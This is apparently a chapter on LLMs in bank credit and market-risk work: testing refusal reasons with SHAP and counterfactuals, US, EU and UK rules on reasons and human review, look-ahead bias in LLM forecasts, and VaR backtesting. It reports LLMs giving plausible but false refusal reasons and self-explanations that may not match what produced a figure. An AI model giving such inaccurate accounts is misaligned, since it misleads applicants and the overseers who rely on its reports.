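Rejected applicants are likely to ask why, and the law often entitles them to an answer. Suppose a self-employed caterer asks the example bank for $20,000. The model returns a PD of 7%, above the bank's limit of 5%, and an LLM drafts a letter saying that the caterer's income is too low. This reason may be wrong, although it sounds plausible for someone who earns $30,000 a year. Lenders often refuse people for low income, and the LLM was trained on many texts that mention this, so it can give that reason without any information about how the model calculated the PD.

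Giving an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal does harm even if the refusal was right. A caterer who is wrongly told that their income was too low may spend a year raising it, apply again and be refused again. If the true cause was a mistake in their credit report, they have no reason to look for it.

### Checking whether the stated reason drove the score

The bank can test the reasons in the letter by changing one input at a time and running the score again. Here it changes only card utilisation, the share of the caterer's credit-card limits already in use.

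| Income | Card utilisation | PD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (actual) | 75% (actual) | 7.0% | Refused |
| $60,000 | 75% | 6.8% | Refused |
| $30,000 | 30% | 3.4% | Approved |
| $60,000 | 30% | 3.0% | Approved |

Doubling the caterer's income lowers the PD by only 0.2 percentage points, so the bank would still refuse the application. Cutting card utilisation to 30% brings the PD under the limit, so the letter should have named card utilisation.

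Inputs are often linked, so changing one can require changing another. If the file also contains a debt-to-income ratio, the tester has to recalculate it whenever income changes, or the test will understate the effect of income. Sometimes no single change is enough. An applicant with a PD of 12% might need both lower card utilisation and fewer recent credit applications to get below 5%.

SHAP values handle such combinations by splitting the gap between an applicant's PD and a baseline PD among all the inputs:

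PD = baseline + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input m

This example uses the last row of the table as the baseline, a typical applicant with a PD of 3.0%. Switching to the caterer's income adds 0.4 points if income changes first, but only 0.2 if card utilisation has already changed. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income contributes 0.3 points. Card utilisation contributes 3.7 points, the average of 3.8 and 3.6. Together they account for the whole gap of 4.0 points between the caterer and the baseline.

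A model with 24 inputs has about 17 million combinations of those inputs, but software can calculate the contributions quickly for decision trees. When an LLM generates the PD itself, every combination takes a separate request, so the bank can only try a sample, and the answers may vary between runs. If the PD for an unchanged file moves by 0.3 points from one run to the next, the bank cannot distinguish a contribution of 0.3 from income from that variation.

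Asking the LLM why it chose 7% is quicker, but its answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the number. Similarly, the explanations in Zhang and Coston's test often mentioned a problem that the code did not address.

### Translating a calculated reason or guessing one

To explain a conventional model with an LLM, a bank can either calculate how much each input contributed to the prediction and have the LLM put that into words, or give the LLM the applicant's details and PD and have it work out the reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011, using 24 inputs per loan. They ranked the inputs by SHAP value for the boosted-tree model and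 multiplied each input by its weight for the logistic regression.

In the translation test, three LLMs had to copy the ranked inputs for 500 loans in the same order, and the prompt didn't allow any explanation. They made one mistake in 3,000 responses, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "2 Months". That is reassuring, but copying a list is easy, and the result doesn't show how often an LLM would add a false cause when writing a whole letter.

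In the second test, the LLMs received the borrower's details and the predicted PD, but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important inputs. Geng and colleagues also tried adding two solved examples to the prompt. The table shows the average share of the four inputs that each LLM named correctly for the boosted trees. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

| | No examples | Two examples |
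|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |
| Four inputs picked at random | 17% | 17% |

Without examples, 39% of the responses named none of the four inputs, and no response named all four. With examples, five of 1,500 responses named all four. For the logistic regression, the LLMs got 6% to 20% right without examples and 18% to 52% with them. Those figures are harder to interpret because multiplying a weight by a borrower's value, without subtracting a typical borrower's value, can put an input near the top just for being a large number for everyone.

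All three LLMs are now old. Current ones might guess better, but they would still be guessing, because the prompt contained nothing about how the model weighed its inputs. A stronger LLM allowed to run the model could calculate the SHAP values, which would make the second method the same as the first.

Even a correct ranking may not give the applicant a useful reason. In one of the solved examples, the most important inputs included the loan's sub-grade, which is LendingClub's own assessment of risk. An applicant told that their sub-grade was poor would have an accurate reason, but would learn little more than that the lender thought them risky. The rankings also appear to include inputs that lowered the PD, such as one borrower's income of $6 million, which a lender should not give as reasons for a refusal.

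The safest arrangement is to calculate each input's contribution, keep only those that counted against the applicant, and attach a human-approved sentence to each. A model with 24 inputs needs only about two dozen such sentences. If the bank uses an LLM to improve the letter's wording, it should then check that the letter gives the calculated reasons and no others.

### What US lenders must tell applicants

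The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for refusals. Lenders must notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "card utilisation" would be enough for the caterer. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, but the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

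Lenders may use any method of finding the reasons that gives results much like those of one of the two methods in the commentary. Both methods identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken over either all applicants or those who only just passed. SHAP values with the average applicant as the baseline seem close to the method that uses all applicants. The choice of baseline can change the reasons, so the bank should choose one during validation and use it for every applicant.

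When a model and a person both take part, the source of the reasons depends on where the application failed. For the example bank, the commentary's rules would work like this:

| What happened | Where the reasons come from |
|---|---|
| The PD was so high that the bank refused automatically | Factors in the score |
| The PD passed, but the officer refused because a major customer was leaving | Factors the officer reviewed |
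| The PD fell in a middle band, and the officer refused after reading the file | Both |

An officer who refuses credit because the applicant lost a customer has to make sure that the letter gives that reason. If software writes every letter from the score, it will blame the score even though the applicant's score was good enough. The bank also can't repeat the key factors that came with a credit bureau's score, because they explain the bureau's score and not the bank's decision.

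The rules for business borrowers depend on the business's revenue. A business with revenue of $1 million or less, such as the caterer's, gets broadly the same protection as a consumer. The lender must tell a larger business, such as the food distributor in the previous section, its decision within a reasonable time, but the business has to ask in writing for the reasons.

The CFPB used to have separate guidance on algorithms. A 2022 circular told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular dealt with lenders that picked the nearest reason from the regulation's sample forms. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, as lists in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*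 (2025) show. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency didn't question the content of any of the 67 withdrawn documents.

The withdrawal changes little for an LLM-written letter, because the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for complicated models. The notes to the sample forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, still say that ticking a listed reason is not enough if the lender didn't use that factor. Examiners may also look at this, since Legal 500 reports that the OCC's November framework covers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices.

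The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not alter the requirement to give applicants accurate reasons. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three main changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for particular groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and removes disparate impact as a basis for liability under the Act. Accurate reasons may now matter more, because a refusal letter is one of the few places where an applicant can discover that a lender used an irrelevant or mistaken factor.

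Regulation B gives applicants a right to reasons but not to a human decision. European law offers more on that point.

### EU data protection law and two court rulings

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. The GDPR protects individuals, so it would cover the caterer as a sole trader but not as a limited company.

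In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with a poor score. If the score had counted only as preparation for the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it to the applicant, and the lender could not have done so because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

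The case involved two companies, but the same reasoning could apply within one. If a bank's officers refuse nearly everyone whose PD exceeds 5%, it is hard to argue that the officers are making the decisions. A supplier that sells LLM-based scores to lenders has even more reason to worry, because its score may count as the decision regardless of the lenders' procedures.

In February 2025, the court ruled on explanations in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be sufficient. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal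 data would have changed the result could be enough.

That is essentially the test in the caterer's table. "With card utilisation of 30% instead of 75%, we would have approved your application" is accurate, short and easy to understand. The letter about income would fail the test, however well the LLM wrote it. The bank can run the test without seeing inside a supplier's LLM, so it has little excuse for giving no explanation. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

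### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores, except systems used to detect financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). An LLM that scores the caterer would be high-risk, but one that scores only limited companies probably would not.

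Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. A screen that shows the officer a probability of default and only lets them accept it would not meet these requirements.

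These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law that postponed them. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that all the duties apply after such a change. A bank that launches an LLM score in 2027 may not keep the exemption for long, because replacing the underlying LLM could well be a significant change.

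Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The lender must provide this explanation even when a human was involved in the decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. This makes the right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The amendment postponed only the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect before then. Either way, a lender that can already produce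 the explanation required by the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would have most of what it needs to comply with Article 86.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Lenders may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires them to tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

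A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A lender can't base a solely automated decision on it without explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. This would rarely restrict a scorecard with a dozen financial inputs, but it might restrict an LLM that reads a year of bank statements, because those will include payments to clinics and churches.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. This has to happen for every decision, so if a lender spot-checks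 one refusal in 20, the other 19 are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the applicant's details doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the guidance was still a draft in August 2026 and is to be followed by a statutory code that courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation. The details may therefore change, but the Act's wording already rules out a purely nominal review.

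Applicants have a separate right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. The ICO expects the reviewer to have all the original data and any new evidence from the applicant (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The lender must respond within a month, or three months if the request is complex. For a loan, the applicant may need to know which data the lender used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. Without those details, the caterer couldn't point out that a card had been closed before the lender pulled the data.

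UK lenders can therefore have officers review every application, or automate decisions and offer a review on request, and cost will influence which they choose. If reading a file takes 20 minutes, reviewing 10,000 applications takes about 3,300 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time officers. If the lender automates and 300 applicants ask for a review, reading their files takes 100 hours. A lender whose officers sign decisions without reading the files is in a worse legal position than one that openly automates, because it will probably assume that the safeguards don't apply, fail to offer them, and so break the law with every significant refusal.

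### When an officer's signature isn't enough

At some of the banks in the ECB's workshops, employees only explain decisions after they are made, which is too late to take part in them. These employees might still provide human intervention, but only if they have the power to reverse a refusal.

Other reviews fail because the officer has too little information. An officer who sees only the PD and the LLM's memo can check whether the memo supports the PD, but not whether either is right. In the caterer's case, the officer needs the credit report and the bank statements. The calculated contributions would also help, because they show that card utilisation deserves more attention than income.

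An officer's authority to overrule the model is the hardest part of human review to judge from outside. Suppose an officer can refuse an applicant with one click, but approving a loan against the score requires a written case and a senior manager's signature. The officer formally has discretion, but the extra work discourages using it. A second approval is reasonable when the officer has a personal connection to the borrower. Requiring one for every departure from the model, and never for agreement, makes it much harder to claim that a person decides.

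In practice, the officer should be able to change four things before the bank tells the caterer anything:

- The data. If the 75% includes a card that the caterer has closed, the officer must be able to correct it and run the score again.
- The result. The officer must be able to approve the loan at a PD of 7%, for instance because a signed catering contract will pay off the cards next month.
- The terms, such as a smaller loan or a guarantee, if the bank would not lend the full $20,000.
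- The stated reasons, so that the letter matches whatever finally decided the application.

Officers who rarely change a model's decisions may still be reviewing them properly, because a good model may seldom need correcting. But if officers reviewed 2,000 refusals and changed none, the bank would struggle to show that their involvement was meaningful. The ICO advises lenders to record how a person took part in each decision. A useful record for the caterer would include which documents the officer opened, what they checked and why they agreed with the model, because a name and a time alone wouldn't show that the officer had reviewed the case.

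## Testing and reviewing market-risk forecasts

A rejected applicant can challenge a credit decision, but people outside a bank are unlikely to notice when its market-risk forecast is too low. The bank can check the forecast itself each evening, when it knows how much its portfolio gained or lost that day. Suppose the example bank holds the $500 million portfolio from the first section, which has a 99% one-day VaR of $11.6 million when daily volatility is 1%. Its risk managers want to know whether an LLM could improve the forecast and how they could tell if it made the forecast worse.

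### Prompted forecasts, LLM-written models and time-series models

The most direct approach is to put recent prices in a prompt and ask for tomorrow's volatility. The usual benchmark is GARCH, a formula that updates its forecast after each day's return:

Tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × today's variance

Variance is volatility squared. The bank estimates the constants ω, α and β from past returns. *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning* (Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with GARCH and similar models. The LLM received seven days of returns and forecast the next day's squared return, a proxy for variance. In another version, it also received five solved examples from a pool of 500. The system classified the market as calm or volatile based on the last three days, and chose more examples from that type of market.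 The table shows average errors for the S&P 500 index of US shares, in units of 0.0001.

| Method | All days | Calm days | Volatile days |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without examples | 1.72 | 0.87 | 5.09 |
| GARCH | 1.34 | 0.71 | 3.86 |
| GJR-GARCH (reacts more to price falls) | 1.33 | 0.72 | 3.76 |
| HAR (combines the past day, week and month) | 1.17 | 0.25 | 4.85 |
| LLM with matched examples | 1.14 | 0.65 | 2.73 |

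Without examples, the LLM did worse than every conventional model. Its forecasts reacted too little when volatility jumped, so a VaR based on them would have been too low when losses were largest. With matched examples, its error on volatile days was 27% below that of GJR-GARCH. Across all days, the LLM beat HAR by less than 3%, and on calm days its error was 2.6 times as large, although the paper's introduction describes the 27% as an overall improvement. The paper doesn't give the test dates, so some may fall within the period that GPT-4o-mini's training text covers.

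An LLM can instead write or select the risk model that produces the forecast. Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025), in *To Trade or Not to Trade*, built such a system at Barclays and the simulation company Simudyne. Given one set of prompts, an LLM writes code for an equation that describes a share price as a trend plus random moves, and ordinary software fits the equation to past prices. Given another set, an LLM compares the simulated prices with the real ones and proposes the next equation. After several rounds, the system calculates VaR from the losses simulated with the chosen equation.

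The researchers first ran seven LLMs on data simulated from three known equations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fitted the data best, but often with an equation that differed from the true one. In one test, random moves were proportional to the share price in the true equation but had a fixed dollar size in the best candidate. If the price doubled, that candidate would show half the true dollar volatility until someone refitted it. A validator could spot this problem by reading the equation, but would approve the candidate if they looked only at the fit.

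Emmanoulopoulos and colleagues then gave the risk figures to an LLM that traded four US shares between September 2024 and April 2025. The average Sharpe ratio, which is return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, rose from 0.88 to 1.40. Those averages exclude six of the 28 combinations of LLM and share, in which all fifteen candidate models failed to run. Better trading results are also weak evidence that VaR is accurate, because a model that overstated risk could improve them by keeping the trader out of a falling market.

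A time-series foundation model is trained on sequences of numbers, such as prices or temperatures, and returns numbers directly. It isn't an LLM, although some designs adapt an LLM's network. *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the two in separate categories. Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) tested one time-series model, Google's TimesFM, on VaR for the S&P 100 index and its member companies, using more than eight years of test data. After extra training on share returns, TimesFM came closer than conventional models to the expected number of days on which losses exceeded VaR. On a broader measure of accuracy, it performed about as well as the best conventional models. It did less well without the extra training.

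The important difference for oversight is that validators can read the equation and code of a model written by an LLM, and rerunning it on the same data gives the same answer. If the LLM is instead prompted for the forecast itself, validators have only a number and perhaps an explanation. They must then judge the forecasts almost entirely by their track record, and an LLM's track record on past dates is easy to misread.

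### How a test on past dates can reward memory

Look-ahead bias can make an LLM's forecasts look better in tests than they will be in use. Suppose a tester asks an LLM to forecast the S&P 500's volatility for 16 March 2020, when the index fell 12% as Covid spread. The prompt contains only earlier prices, but the LLM was trained on many later articles about the crash, so its forecast can draw on the crash itself. The tester then mistakes a high forecast for skill. This advantage disappears when the bank uses the same LLM to forecast tomorrow's volatility, because no articles about tomorrow's market exist yet.

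Information from after the forecast date is harder to find in a model than in its inputs, because someone can check the date of every input. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much of this information one LLM could reproduce. They asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for past values of economic and market series, including the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares.

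| GPT-4o's answers | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| VIX: average error | 0.3% (last nine years) | 21% |
| S&P 500 daily close: average error | 0.6% | 17% |
| S&P 500 direction, given the previous two closes | 81% correct | 54% correct |

An LLM that can reproduce the VIX this closely could produce an excellent VaR record for those years without any ability to forecast. The last row also shows that a tester who looked only at the average error in the index level would have missed the change after the cutoff. When the prompt included the previous two closes, that error rose only from 0.50% to 0.64%, because an index rarely moves far in a day.

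Telling the LLM to ignore later information doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. Past its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though on only a few quarters. They also prove that a tester can't separate skill from memory using forecasts for dates within the training period. A good forecast could come from either, and a bad one could come from an LLM imitating what forecasters believed at the time.

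Look-ahead bias affects some tasks much more than others. An LLM asked to copy a reported figure from a 2007 document should give the same answer whatever happened in 2008. But if it is asked to list the document's main risks, an LLM trained on accounts of the financial crisis is likely to pick out the ones that materialised. To judge how vulnerable a task is, testers can ask whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next.

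Federal Reserve research found a subtler form of contamination. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on US statistics. The model reproduced unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the short-term swings in economic growth. Its growth figures mixed first published estimates with later revisions, even when the researchers asked for only one or the other. The study also found some evidence that the next quarter's figure influenced the model's estimates, even when the prompt told it not to use later information. For a typical past date, the model would probably treat at least some major statistics as published before they were. A model simulating a forecaster in October 2008 could therefore use figures that nobody had at the time.

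*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, shows that simulating past forecasts can make a model seem better at forecasting than it is. The researchers collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time, before the official figures existed. These forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. When the researchers instead prompted ChatGPT to simulate forecasts made at past dates, the results were about as accurate as standard benchmarks.

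### Testing on what the model has not seen

The cleanest test uses dates after the training data ends, but a supplier's stated cutoff may not be precise enough. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure the cutoff with *FinCutBench*, a benchmark that has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They ask a model each question three times without documents, plot its accuracy by month and fit a curve that starts high, declines and levels off. They take the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's financial knowledge, and repeat the calculation on resampled questions to see how far the date moves. A bank should start its test after the boundary, and later still if the date is uncertain. It should also switch off web search, which would let the LLM look up the outcome.

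Live forecasts avoid the question of dates, since nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. *ChatMacro* uses this method, and *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses it for economic statistics. A bank can do the same by saving each forecast in a file that nobody can edit afterwards, before the market opens.

Masking is meant to make past data usable for testing by removing names and dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o company earnings calls without names, places, dates or figures. One call still mentioned production delays, a large order and a change in tax law, and GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft from every one of their calls. Prices can be just as recognisable. A series that falls 9.5%, rises 9.3% and then falls 12% on consecutive trading days is almost certainly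 the S&P 500 in March 2020.

Masking has failed if the LLM identifies the masked file, but even if it doesn't, it may still be using memorized information about the industry or the period. Removing more detail makes recognition harder, but *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out that masking can damage the meaning of the text. A poor result might then mean only that the testers removed information needed for the forecast.

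A third method is to train a model only on text from before the test period. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models rated 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and the researchers simulated trading on the ratings. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were rated by a model whose data ended before that year, and 3.65 when the latest model rated all the headlines. In an earlier study, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that a time-limited model did about as well as leading models in a similar task, and concluded that look-ahead bias in that task was modest.

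So look-ahead bias doesn't always ruin a result. But both studies predict next-day returns on individual shares, and an LLM has probably seen far more text about the volatility of famous crises than about those returns. Time-limited models also can't show that the LLM a bank wants to use is free of look-ahead bias. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that they are smaller and weaker than leading open models. They are most useful for measuring how much memorisation improves results on a particular task. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing a time-limited model with an ordinary model of similar size. As an alternative, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation.

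*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of LLM trading systems and found that only 50 reported the basic safeguard of splitting their data by date. This is enough for a conventional model, which learns only from the data its developers give it. For an LLM, the test period must also start after its training data ends. A risk manager can reasonably disregard a supplier's results from any earlier period.

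### Counting the days when losses exceed VaR

Once the bank has a clean period, it can backtest VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded VaR. It should count them twice, using the actual profit or loss and then the result it would have had if its traders had made no trades that day. The second count is needed because a trader who sells in time can keep the actual loss below VaR even when the forecast was bad.

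Over 250 trading days, a correct 99% VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Under the Basel Committee's rules for banks that calculate market-risk capital with their own models, up to four exceptions is in the green zone, five to nine is in the yellow zone and ten or more is in the red zone. Under the current standard, the bank multiplies its modelled capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, and the multiplier rises through the yellow zone to 2 in the red.

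If exceptions are independent and each day has probability p of producing one, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

The table compares a correct model with one that losses exceed on 2% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (p = 1%) | Faulty model (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
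| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Green zone in total | 89.2% | 43.9% |

The faulty model produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, understating volatility by 12% is enough to double the exceptions, and it would lower the example bank's VaR from $11.6 million to $10.3 million. A larger error is easier to catch. In the first section, a forecast of 0.8% when volatility was really 1% raised the exception rate to about 3%, and that model would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. Even a correct model leaves the green zone in about one year in nine.

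More data makes the test much more reliable. With a limit of 14 exceptions over 1,000 days, a correct model would pass about 92% of the time, and a model that produces exceptions on 2% of days would pass only about 10% of the time. A bank can easily run GARCH on 1,000 past days, but for a prompted LLM, those four years would mostly fall within the period its training data covers. If the LLM's knowledge ends four months before the test, the bank has about 85 usable days. The 2% model has a roughly even chance of producing no more than one exception in that time, so a good result is weak evidence that a model is correct. The usable period may shrink again every time the supplier replaces the LLM.

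To learn more from a short period, the bank can also test a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed about four times in 85 days, and compare every daily volatility forecast with what the market did. It can test several portfolios, although these provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests because they all cover the same market days. The safest course is to run the LLM alongside the existing model for a year without using the LLM's forecasts. If an LLM wrote the model, validators can run the finished code on decades of data. They should still treat good results for 2008 or 2020 with some caution, because the LLM's training text may have covered those crises and influenced its choice of equation.

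The timing of exceptions matters as well as their number. If exceptions were independent, two would fall on consecutive days in only about one year in 40. *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025) describes research on US banks' own models around the 2008 financial crisis. Losses rarely exceeded VaR before or after the crisis, but during it exceptions were far more frequent than the models predicted and came in clusters, because the models had adjusted too slowly. Four exceptions in one week therefore deserve an investigation even if the year's count is still in the green zone. Gross and colleagues also cite evidence that banks can benefit from understating VaR, because the penalty for extra exceptions may be smaller than the capital saved.

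VaR and its exceptions leave out how large the worst losses are. Expected shortfall fills that gap by averaging the losses on the worst days. The current Basel standard uses the worst 2.5%:

Expected shortfall = average loss on the worst 2.5% of days

With bell-curve returns, the example bank's expected shortfall is $11.7 million, almost the same as its 99% VaR of $11.6 million. If a trader then sells options that make the portfolio lose $100 million about one day in 1,000, VaR rises only to $11.8 million, because such a day is too rare to affect the 1% threshold much. Expected shortfall rises to $15.3 million.

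Expected shortfall is harder to test. The worst 2.5% of days is about six days a year, and the $100 million loss might not occur for several years. The Basel standard therefore bases capital on expected shortfall but still requires banks to backtest by counting VaR exceptions. Neither measure helps if the forecast is based on data from a period without a crisis, so people have to ask separately what the portfolio would lose in a crisis.

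### What a risk manager checks each day

Backtesting takes months, but signs of many failures are visible the same day. These failures often start in the data that feeds the model, where a better LLM would make no difference.

Stale prices can make a portfolio look less risky than it is. A bond that rarely trades may show the same price for two weeks because nobody has updated it, so it appears to carry no risk. If a fifth of the example portfolio has frozen prices, and everything in it normally moves together, measured volatility falls from 1% to 0.8% and VaR from $11.6 million to $9.3 million. An LLM given only the portfolio's returns can't tell whether the market is calm or the data feed is broken. The risk manager can check by listing every price that hasn't changed for, say, three days and comparing it with dealers' quotes or the prices of similar bonds.

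Positions can also go missing between the trading system and the risk system, perhaps because a trader booked a deal after the nightly transfer. The two systems should agree on the number of positions and their total value. Comparing total value alone isn't enough, since a missing purchase and a missing sale of the same size cancel out. VaR will be too low if a risky position is missing and too high if a hedge is missing.

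The next check is whether the day's profit or loss makes sense:

Unexplained result = actual result − (sensitivities × market moves) − new trades and fees

A sensitivity is how much the portfolio gains or loses when one price or rate moves by a set amount. Suppose the portfolio loses $4.0 million, of which falling share prices explain $2.5 million and interest rates $0.4 million. New trades and fees had no effect, so the other $1.1 million is unexplained. The total loss is well below VaR, so it isn't an exception, but the unexplained part suggests a wrong price or a risk that the model omits. If the portfolio carries an omitted risk every day, its VaR is always too low.

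A sudden fall in VaR deserves as much attention as a rise, although it usually gets less. A rise may breach a limit and force someone to act, whereas a fall gives traders room for larger positions. The risk manager can find the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Step | VaR |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's figure | $11.6 million |
| Use today's positions | $11.0 million |
| Also use today's market data | $10.8 million |
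| Also use today's model | $7.2 million |

Sales and calmer markets account for $0.8 million of the fall, and a change in the model for $3.6 million. An LLM drafting the daily commentary might attribute the whole fall to calmer markets, which would sound reasonable but be mostly wrong. The reasons in the commentary should come from a table like this one, just as the reasons in a refusal letter should come from a calculation.

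The LLM behind a prompted forecast may have changed even if nobody at the bank touched it. The risk manager can rerun yesterday's prompt to see whether the answer changes, and compare each forecast with one from GARCH. If the LLM forecasts 0.6% and GARCH forecasts 1.1%, someone should find out why before the bank uses the lower figure. The LLM might be right, for example because its forecast reflects news that a feared event won't happen, which the risk manager can check.

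### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how a bank can have most of these warnings and still explain them away. No LLM was involved. The main accounts are reports by the bank's task force in January 2013 and by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations two months later.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. From London, it also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. Its positions became so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. According to the Senate report, the face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

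In January the office's rising VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit for four days. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month it approved a new VaR model for the office. The office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, while its positions kept growing. A risk manager who measured the effects of the model and the positions separately would have seen at once that the reduction came from the model.

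The task force found that the new model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. The bank's model reviewers knew about the manual process and asked for it to be automated, but they approved the model before this happened and after only limited backtesting. People in the office were pressing for a quick approval at the time.

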